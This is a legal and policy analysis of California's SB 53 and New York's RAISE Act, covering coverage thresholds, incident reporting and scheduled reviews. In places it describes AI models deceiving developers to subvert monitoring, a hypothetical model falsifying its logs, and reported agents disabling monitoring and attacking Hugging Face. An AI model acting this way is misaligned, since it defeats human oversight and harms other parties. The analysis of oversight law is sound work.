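# Review and Update Provisions in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

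## What the two laws require and which reviews they schedule

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence models. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the companies that build these models to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. They also require state bodies to collect evidence and report it to legislators on a fixed schedule. It is an open question whether these reviews can lead to stronger rules by themselves or only help politicians who already want them.

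### Where the laws came from

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a full shutdown capability in covered models and yearly outside audits. In his veto message (quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis), he objected to any solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a working group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the legislature's attempt to put that report into law. A later California State Assembly analysis described it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

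The RAISE Act was stricter when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on a rewrite. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, S8828, which repealed the original article and replaced it with one that DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as aligned with SB 53.

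### Which models and companies count

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match, almost word for word, those in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute.

Both laws define a "foundation model" as a model that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceeded this threshold in July 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more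 than 200 by 2030.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. DWT points out that this excludes companies that only license, host or build applications on someone else's model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's largest models and still have only the lighter set of duties.

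Catastrophic risk has two parts, and a risk must satisfy both. The first is scale: a frontier developer's work on or use of a frontier model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The second is what the model does in that incident. It must:

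- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum lists the scale of harm and the kinds of conduct as parallel items, so it is easy to miss that the definition requires both. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent meets the definition only if harm on the stated scale is also foreseeable. Both statutes exclude risks from information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

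A critical safety incident, the event that developers must report, is any one of four things:

1. Someone without authorisation gains access to, modifies or extracts a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
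4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that this is a high bar for a critical safety incident. Stealing a frontier model's weights does not qualify if nobody is hurt. Only the deception clause covers cases where no harm has happened yet, and it still requires the developer to conclude that catastrophic risk has increased.

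### What developers must do

The heaviest duty applies only to large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which both statutes call a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company regards a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using its models inside the company. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

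Both statutes let the company choose its own standards and methods and require it to follow them. Neither sets how safe a model has to be. This gives a cautious lawyer some reason to prefer a vague framework to a precise one, since vague promises are harder to break. New York's wording slightly reduces that incentive because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while in California it must describe how it "approaches" each one.

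Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the safety framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years.

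Other information goes to the state in confidence. Large frontier developers send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. In California the developer may set another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the agency has to agree to it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and, in New York, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

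Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. SB 53 also protects certain employees who disclose dangers or violations.

In California, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by hiding an incident does not face them.

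### The calendar of reviews

These duties produce documents that both legislatures meant to inform later lawmaking. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. The report says SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for future policy. The statute's findings note that smaller developers' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York assemblymember Alex Bores similarly said he expected it to prepare the way for more "disclosure, learning, and legislative action", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

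The following provisions are meant to give lawmakers evidence or to let an agency act on it. The "DFS office" is the office in New York's Department of Financial Services that administers the RAISE Act. Its official name is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Responsible body | Section | Date | Content | Recipient |
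| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Department of Technology | Business and Professions Code § 22757.14(a)–(c) | On or before 1 January 2027, then yearly | Advice on whether three of the law's definitions need changing, and in what way: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | Legislature |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Business and Professions Code § 22757.13(g) | Beginning 1 January 2027, then yearly | Anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed | Legislature and Governor |
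| California Attorney General | Business and Professions Code § 22757.14(d) | Beginning 1 January 2027, then yearly | Anonymised, aggregated information on the reports from covered employees (those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents) that the Attorney General has reviewed | Legislature and Governor |
| California Government Operations Agency, for a 14-member consortium | Government Code § 11546.8(f) | On or before 1 January 2027, once | Framework for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster | Legislature |
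| DFS office, New York | General Business Law § 1422(7) | Beginning 1 January 2028, then yearly | Anonymised, aggregated incident information; anything the office deems relevant to frontier model safety; recommended updates to the RAISE Act, if any; other relevant developments | Governor; majority and minority leaders of both chambers; chair and ranking member of one technology committee in each chamber |
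| DFS office, New York | General Business Law § 1429 | No date | Power to adopt regulations that implement the RAISE Act, and to consider further reporting or publication requirements | None |

The Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must produce reports "beginning" on that day, which could mean either that their first reports are due then or that their duty only starts then. California's public register of agency reports treats the date as a deadline for all of them. The register's page for the Department of Technology, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing, and neither do its pages for the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General or the CalCompute consortium. The register omits that the section requiring the CalCompute report has no effect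 until the legislature appropriates money to fund that section.

Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the first reports are due a year after the law takes effect. New York requires a single report covering what California splits between agencies. The DFS office may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, while the remit of California's Department of Technology is limited to three definitions. On 18 November 2026, six weeks before the first Californian deadline, Newsom proposed much stronger rules, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

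### Five degrees of force

A review clause can oblige people to do very different things, and the word "review" hides the difference. A useful test is to ask what happens to the rule if legislators do nothing. Take an imaginary law that caps fines at $1 million, a figure that inflation slowly erodes. Its drafters could provide for the cap's review in five ways, in rising order of legal force:

1. An optional study. An agency may examine whether the cap is still high enough. If it never gets round to this, it has broken no duty and the cap stays.
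2. A mandatory report. The agency must examine the cap and send its findings to the legislature by a set date. Once it has delivered them, everyone has done what the law asks. To raise the cap, a legislator still has to introduce a bill, both chambers have to pass it and the governor has to sign it (or the chambers have to override a veto).
3. A duty to respond. The legislature, or whoever else receives the report, must do something about it within a fixed time, such as holding a hearing, taking a vote or publishing reasons for rejecting the advice. The answer may still be no, but the recipient can no longer simply ignore the report.
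4. An agency's power to change the rule. The agency can raise the cap by regulation, without a new statute. It can go only as far as the legislature's grant allows, and unless the law also orders it to act, it may leave the power unused.
5. Automatic change or expiry. The cap rises with a price index every year, or the whole law lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Here inaction by legislators no longer preserves the rule. Indexing makes the imaginary law stronger over time with no further vote, while an expiry date gives the law's opponents a chance to end it by blocking renewal.

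The order reflects legal force, not practical influence. A mandatory report can greatly help a legislator who has a bill ready and needs evidence for it, and a power to write regulations does little if the agency lacks the staff or the will to use it.

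## California's yearly recommendations on which developers are covered

SB 53 requires yearly reports from California's agencies, but only the Department of Technology's has to include advice on changing the law. That advice is limited to which models and companies the law covers, and legislators may ignore it. Earlier drafts of the bill gave much the same task to officials who could have changed the coverage rule themselves.

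### The Department's task

Section 22757.14(a) requires the Department to assess each year "recent evidence and developments relevant to the purposes of this chapter" (as reproduced by AGORA), which is broad enough to include research papers, new models, foreign laws and accidents. But the section does not empower the Department to obtain information that developers keep private. Developers' incident reports and summaries of their internal risk assessments go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. That office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to "appropriate state agencies", so the Department could see those reports if either chose to share them. The clause permitting this does not mention the summaries.

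The Department must then recommend "whether and how" to update three definitions. The statute fixes an aim for each:

- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to frontier developers with ample resources.

The Department must advise on "whether" to update the definitions, so a report that recommends no change fulfils the duty. The Department may also propose a different measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of the near-final bill, read the section as allowing definitions based on a model's capabilities instead of revenue or raw computing power.

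Subdivision (b) lists five things that the Department must take into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. How early a person can tell whether a definition will cover them, ideally before training or deploying a model.
4. How complicated it is to work out who is covered, with a preference for simpler tests.
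5. Whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three correspond to criteria in the working group's report on frontier AI policy, which compared thresholds by "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability". They can also conflict with accuracy. Before training a model, a company knows how much compute it plans to use and what its revenue was last year, but it cannot know what the model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. A definition based on dangerous capabilities might therefore identify the right models but do badly on early warning and simplicity.

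Under the first consideration, if a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the Department "shall align" with it to the extent that doing so is consistent with SB 53's purposes. The Department need only consider federal guidance and international standards. Suppose Congress set the threshold for frontier models at 10^27 operations. The Department would have to decide whether models between 10^26 and 10^27 were still at the frontier. If they were not, it would have to recommend the federal figure. If they were, it could decline, arguing that alignment would defeat the law's purposes. In either case, SB 53's threshold would stay at 10^26 until California's legislature changed it.

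Under subdivision (c) the report goes to the legislature alone, which does not have to reply.

### What lies outside the mandate

The three definitions determine which developers must obey SB 53, and the review does not cover what those developers must do. The Department has no mandate to recommend a new subject for safety frameworks, a shorter deadline for incident reports, a penalty above $1 million or independent audits. It also has no mandate to review the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine what developers must report to the state. Nothing in the section forbids the Department from commenting on these matters voluntarily.

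The list of definitions the Department reviews does not include "foundation model", though every frontier model has to be one. A system that only designs proteins is too specialised to count as a foundation model, so it would stay outside the law however dangerous it became and whatever compute threshold the Department proposed. Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 warned that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous as large ones or more so.

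The other limit is that the same few definitions trigger nearly all of the law's duties. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the working group's draft report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), praised it for recognising that different risks merit policies with "different inclusion criteria". SB 53 partly does this by having two tiers of developer. But the Department could not recommend a higher compute threshold for transparency reports than for incident reports without proposing to rewrite the duties themselves.

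### The Department cannot update the law

Some legal summaries wrongly suggest that the Department can update the law itself. National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) says the Department must "update the law to keep pace with the industry", though its next sentence refers to annual recommendations. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), by Justin Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general, describes the Department as able to update the definition of a frontier model. *From Veto to Victory*, by the law firm BCLP, claims that the review "ensures the regulation stays current".

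The Department can recommend changes to which developers SB 53 covers, but it cannot make those changes itself. Section 22757.14(a) to (c) orders it to "make recommendations" and submit a report, and does not authorize it to issue binding rules. Elsewhere, SB 53 does give an agency that power, stating that the Office of Emergency Services "may adopt regulations" on which federal rules can stand in for state incident reporting. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, credits the Department with "broader regulatory authority" in its overview, but its detailed table correctly notes that the recommendations "require legislative adoption". A company that trains a model in January 2027 will therefore face the 10^26 threshold whatever the Department has recommended.

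The bill's paperwork may have caused some of the confusion. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) states that the Department would only offer guidance. It also reproduces statements from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, that describe a power, already removed from the bill, for the Attorney General to change who is covered.

### How a power became a recommendation

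The task of keeping the definitions current went through three versions in about a year.

| | SB 1047, final text (2024) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | Government Operations Agency, with approval from a Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
| Legal form | Binding regulation | Binding regulation | Report to the legislature |
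| Subject | Compute thresholds for training and for fine-tuning | Definition of "large developer", including the choice of yardstick | Three definitions, including the choice of yardstick |
| Aim | Models that pose a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harm | Well-resourced developers at the frontier | Models and developers at the frontier; for the top tier, well-resourced ones |
| First date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
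| If the official does nothing | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays |

California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) had the most forceful text. Under it, the Government Operations Agency "shall issue regulations" every year to update two compute thresholds, 10^26 operations for training a model from scratch and 3 x 10^25 for fine-tuning an existing one. The regulations needed approval from a nine-member board "independent of the Department of Technology", the agency that now gives the advice. SB 1047 also raised its dollar thresholds automatically each year with California's consumer prices. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is not indexed, so inflation alone will slowly bring more companies into the upper tier.

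The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was broader in one respect than SB 1047, which only let its agency adjust compute figures. Bennett (2025) explains in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* that the draft would have let the Attorney General replace compute with a test based on capabilities or money. His analysis is inconsistent about whether the Attorney General had to act. He writes in the summary that the bill "permits" new regulations, but in the commentary that the Attorney General is "required" to make them.

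That draft also barred the Attorney General from extending the law to poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, until a new statute allowed it. If he concluded that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal. Section 22757.14, as enacted, requires nobody to make such a report, although the legislature's findings accept that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

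The Attorney General's power was removed from the bill between July and the version of 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among many changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others included dropping the audits planned from 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee does not say which organisation asked for any of the changes.

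The known opponents were mostly technology and business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless amended. In the letter excerpts printed in the two September analyses, none of these groups asks to end the rulemaking power. The last three jointly complain that a revenue threshold misses small developers of dangerous models. The Chamber of Progress criticizes an earlier threshold based on the cost of compute, partly because that cost keeps changing. A regulator with power to revise the definitions could have addressed both complaints. Industry opposition is therefore the documented reason for the change, but these analyses do not identify who requested it.

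Cost could also have played a part, though neither analysis gives it as the reason. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff for its work under the bill. The estimate does not separate rulemaking from handling incidents and bringing cases.

Legislators might reasonably want to decide for themselves which developers SB 53 covers. The Attorney General enforces the law, and a power to redefine "large developer" would have let the same official decide whom it covers. But the working group had urged policymakers to ensure that "mechanisms exist" to update both the threshold numbers and the metrics, and the Secure AI Project's coalition presented the Attorney General's power as the way to do it. A yearly report leads to an update only when the legislature acts on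 it.

### How a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold uses the amount of compute used to develop a model as a proxy for its capabilities. This proxy becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If a given capability needs compute C today and that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the capability will need C / r^t after t years.

A capability that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 3.7 x 10^24 in three years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or about 4.6 x 10^23 if it fell sixfold a year. The requirement would drop below 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act (which regulators there can revise), after about 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one.

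These rates are illustrations, but the choice of estimate matters because doubling the yearly factor makes an eightfold difference after three years. The rate may also differ between capabilities. A fall in the compute needed to write software might be poor evidence of how much compute a model would need to learn to help with a biological weapon. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall, but offered no figure. The statute has none either, so the Department would have to choose an estimate and defend it.

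Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. The committee cites projections from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, that some models would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. A threshold that kept pace with the hundredfold increase from 2026 to 2030 would rise from 10^26 to 10^28 operations. Over the same four years, at the threefold yearly rate, the compute needed for a capability that initially took 10^26 operations would fall to about 1.2 x 10^24.

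SB 1047 directed its regulator to target models that pose a significant risk, so a fall in the cost of developing dangerous capabilities would have been a reason to lower the threshold. SB 53 directs the Department to target the frontier instead. Based on the figures above, the Department could faithfully recommend raising the threshold a hundredfold, which would exempt models at least as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2025.

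Even under SB 1047, the agency could not have covered cheap new models by lowering the compute threshold. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training also cost more than $100 million, and the agency had no power to change that condition. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3.7 x 10^24 would cost about $3.7 million at the same price per operation. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 likewise limited the Attorney General to well-resourced developers. California would have needed a new statute under any of the three versions to cover dangerous models from small companies.

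### Small developers and unpublished figures

The committee's analysis lists R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a frontier model, along with systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Under the statute's narrower definition, R1 would count only if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek would have to publish a safety framework only if it also had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates. The working group had used DeepSeek as its example of why thresholds based on a developer's size "may inadvertently ignore key players".

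The Department could respond by recommending a lower revenue figure, such as the $100 million that was in the bill for part of 2025. Dropping the revenue test would be harder to recommend, because the statute directs the Department to make the term "large frontier developer" fit well-resourced companies.

Small models can also gain the abilities of large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a more capable "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's performance with far less compute. Curl points out that a company could train a large teacher and release a distilled student that falls below the threshold. He suggests counting the teacher's compute towards the student's total. Gluck notes that New York's original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The rewritten act follows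 California's definition, which has no such clause.

Outsiders trying to apply the compute threshold also need compute figures that developers may not publish. Alibaba did not disclose the compute behind Qwen, its family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Curl notes that both the state and a company that fine-tunes such a model may be unable to tell whether the cumulative compute has passed 10^26 operations. Outsiders have even less information about closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

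SB 53 does little to fill this gap. A transparency report must give a model's release date and the languages it supports, but not the compute used to develop it. The current definition of a frontier model therefore does poorly on external verifiability, the fifth consideration on the Department's list. The obvious remedy would be to require developers to publish compute figures, but the Department's required review covers definitions, not duties.

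### A review can also shrink the law

Much of SB 53's text suggests that the yearly updates would limit the number of developers covered rather than increase it. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as an answer to "scope creep", the tendency of a fixed threshold to catch more companies as training budgets grow. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, which describes the Department's role correctly, quotes the projection of over 200 frontier models by the start of 2030. That many models could hardly all be at the frontier, so if the projection holds, the Department will have good grounds in the statute for recommending a higher threshold. A finding in SB 53 against "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" would support that recommendation.

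Narrowing the definition of "frontier developer" would be sensible. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and the compute for the original model counted towards the total, the company might technically become a frontier developer. Its revenue could then put it in the upper tier, although it has nothing to do with advancing AI. But if the original model's compute didn't count, companies that sell AI products built on powerful open-weight models could avoid coverage. Curl would keep the cumulative count and limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would exclude Airbnb but still cover Google.

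Raising the compute threshold would be less precise, because it would exempt every developer below the new threshold from transparency reports and incident reporting, including developers whose models had grown more dangerous since 2025 without using more compute. The Department could warn legislators of this in its report, since it has to consider the purposes of the law, but it has no instruction to measure the danger of the models that a new definition would exclude.

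### The first review

On its web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited public comments for its first report through a form with a field for each of the three definitions and one for optional input. It said it would review only comments submitted through the form before 1 June 2026, and it planned information sessions on how to take part.

The form was poorly suited to finding out how much compute developers use. The California Department of Technology told contributors to leave out confidential and proprietary information and warned that it might publish every response with the sender's name. A developer that treats its compute figures as a trade secret could not have supplied them without breaking those instructions.

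Neither the consultation page (as of May 2026) nor California's register of agency reports (as of August) includes a draft, a summary of the responses or the number of staff working on the task.

The timetable adds to the ageing problem. Comments closed seven months before the report's deadline, so the first report can reflect later developments only through the Department's own research. If legislators then adopted a recommendation on the same calendar as SB 53, with a signature in September and effect from the following January, the new definition would apply from 1 January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. Over that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost sixfold at the slower rate in the example above, and about seventeenfold at the faster one.

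## Incident reports and the yearly summary for California's legislators

The Department of Technology has to rely largely on public evidence, but the Office of Emergency Services receives confidential reports from developers. From 1 January 2027, it must summarise these reports every year for the legislature and the governor. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code sets out the steps from an incident to that summary, and each step leaves out some information. Most is lost at the start, because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that it may not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

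### From discovery to report

Suppose on 3 March 2027 a developer finds that a frontier model it uses internally has falsified its activity logs, hiding actions that the developer's monitoring would have stopped. The developer first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. If it is, the developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services by 18 March, 15 days after discovery.

Because the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, a developer that monitors its models badly may never have to report anything. Its safety framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the company chooses the method. An incident can also interfere with its own discovery. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents (models that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions) it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts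 and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The statute is unclear about when the 15 days begin. They run from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean the day the developer learns of the event or the later day when it concludes that the event meets the definition. Under the second reading, a long internal investigation would postpone the deadline.

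SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it has caused death or bodily injury. A developer that loses control of a model that is about to hurt someone, but has not yet done so, therefore has no 24-hour duty unless the event fits another part of the definition. The 24-hour warning also goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, so the Office of Emergency Services may not hear of it until day 15.

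The office must provide a channel for developers and members of the public to report incidents. Under the text AGORA reproduces, the channel must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The office could ask for more, but SB 53 does not require it to ask about the cause, the extent of the harm or what the developer has done to prevent a repeat.

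A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. This matters because the report is due within 15 days of discovery, which is early in the investigation of a complicated incident. OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, on 21 July 2026. Even if it discovered the attack only that day, any report was due by 5 August. In late September, OpenAI disclosed, based on its review of model activity, that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported.

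Developers have reasons both to report a doubtful case and to keep quiet about it. A large frontier developer that wrongly fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million, though the Attorney General would have to find out about the event and prove that it met the definition. A developer that reports must explain in writing why the incident qualifies. In a case of deception, that means conceding that its model has demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using the concession in a lawsuit. Some lawyers would advise against reporting unless the case was clear.

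### Review and secrecy

The office must review every incident report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public. The yearly summary covers incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous summary. If a security researcher reports an incident that the developer did not report, and the office does not review that report, the summary will omit the incident. SB 53 also sets no deadline for review. An incident reported in December 2027 but not reviewed until mid-January 2028 would first appear in the January 2029 summary.

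SB 53 does not define "review." Section 22757.13 gives the office no power to demand documents, question employees or order the developer to fix anything. The office could call the developer with questions, but the developer could decline to answer. If the office accepts a federal reporting scheme as a substitute, developers that use the scheme may not have to report to California.

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets the public request state documents. The legislature's stated reason is that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair concern while a security flaw remains unfixed, but the exemption has no end date. A researcher in 2035 will have no right under the Act to see a report from 2026, even if the developer fixed the problem years earlier. Outsiders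 therefore cannot compare the yearly summary with the reports behind it.

The exemption leaves the developer free to publish whatever it likes about its own incident. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and commissioned an independent one (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Readers of those reports will probably know more about the attack than the yearly summary could lawfully reveal.

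### Anonymising a handful of reports

The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents". SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated" and sets no minimum level of detail, so a single sentence giving the number of incidents would arguably meet this requirement. The office could voluntarily give more detail by also breaking the total down by the four kinds of incident, stating how many involved internal use, and giving the average time between discovery and report.

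Anonymising and aggregating work well with large numbers. If a thousand hospitals report 20,000 medication errors, a table of errors by type is informative and reveals almost nothing about any one hospital. Both methods are likely to work less well for frontier AI, because it has only a few developers.

If the office reviews five incidents in a year, sorting them by the four kinds of incident and by whether they involved internal use gives eight categories. Any category with only one incident describes that incident, and a reader who follows the news may be able to name the company. The office can avoid this by merging categories, but if it merges them all, readers learn only that there were five incidents.

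Competitors can work out more from the summary than the public can. If only two companies have filed reports and the summary gives a total of five, a company that filed two knows that the other filed three. The office might instead publish a range, such as "fewer than ten", but that would hide a rise from two incidents to eight.

SB 53 makes no exception for incidents that are already public. A summary that described hundreds of agents attacking a platform for AI models would identify OpenAI, so the office may feel obliged to leave out the description even though OpenAI has published its own.

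Small counts are also poor evidence of a trend. Assume that incidents happen independently of one another at an average rate of two a year. The number in any year then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of four or more is

1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3) ≈ 0.14.

A year with at least twice the average number of incidents would therefore happen about once in seven years by chance alone. If the count rose from two to four, legislators could not safely conclude that AI had become more dangerous. Nor would a drop from four to two show that the law was working. A count of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong, that developers failed to notice or report incidents, or that serious events fell outside the definition.

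The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Unlike a developer that redacts its safety framework, the office does not have to describe or justify what it leaves out, so legislators may not be able to tell that anything is missing.

In the example of the falsified logs, legislators would hear about the incident almost ten months after the developer discovered it. They might learn that one developer had reported one case of deception, but they would not learn which developer or model was involved. They also might not learn how the model had avoided the monitoring, which they would need to know to write a better rule.

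### The risk summaries that stay with the office

The yearly report does not have to cover the summaries of risk from internal use that large frontier developers send to the office, normally every three months. SB 53 does not expressly forbid the office to discuss these summaries in general terms, but it limits access to people who need to know, which would discourage even an anonymised digest.

An incident report describes something that has already happened, while a risk assessment might alert the state beforehand. If a legislator wanted to know whether models used inside the companies were becoming more likely to circumvent oversight, four quarterly assessments from each leading company would be more informative than a count of the year's incidents.

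The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's research environment, before one of the models involved was publicly released. Such incidents make the quarterly summaries on internal use more relevant, but SB 53 does not define "internal use", and a developer might argue that testing a model is different from using it.

### Sending legislators the reports themselves

Subdivision (e) of section 22757.13 could matter more than the yearly summary. It lets the office and the Attorney General send individual incident reports at any time to legislators and the governor, as well as to federal and other state bodies. They do not have to anonymise the reports or combine them with others.

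Before forwarding an individual incident report, officials must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they may still forward a report that poses such risks. The yearly summary "shall not" include information that would compromise those interests. Legislators can therefore lawfully receive details in an individual report that the summary has to omit.

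In the example, this could mean that the developer reports the falsified logs on 18 March, the office reviews the report within a week, and a legislative committee has it by the end of the month, with the company and the model named. Legislators could then use it while they were still amending that year's bills.

Section 22757.13 gives legislators no right to demand an incident report and does not require an official who withholds one to explain why. A committee may not know that a report exists. The yearly summary could help, because a committee chair who reads that the office reviewed three incidents can ask for those reports. If the office refuses, the chair can ask the Attorney General, who is separately elected and does not answer to the governor. But developers do not file incident reports with the Attorney General, so he can forward only those he has obtained.

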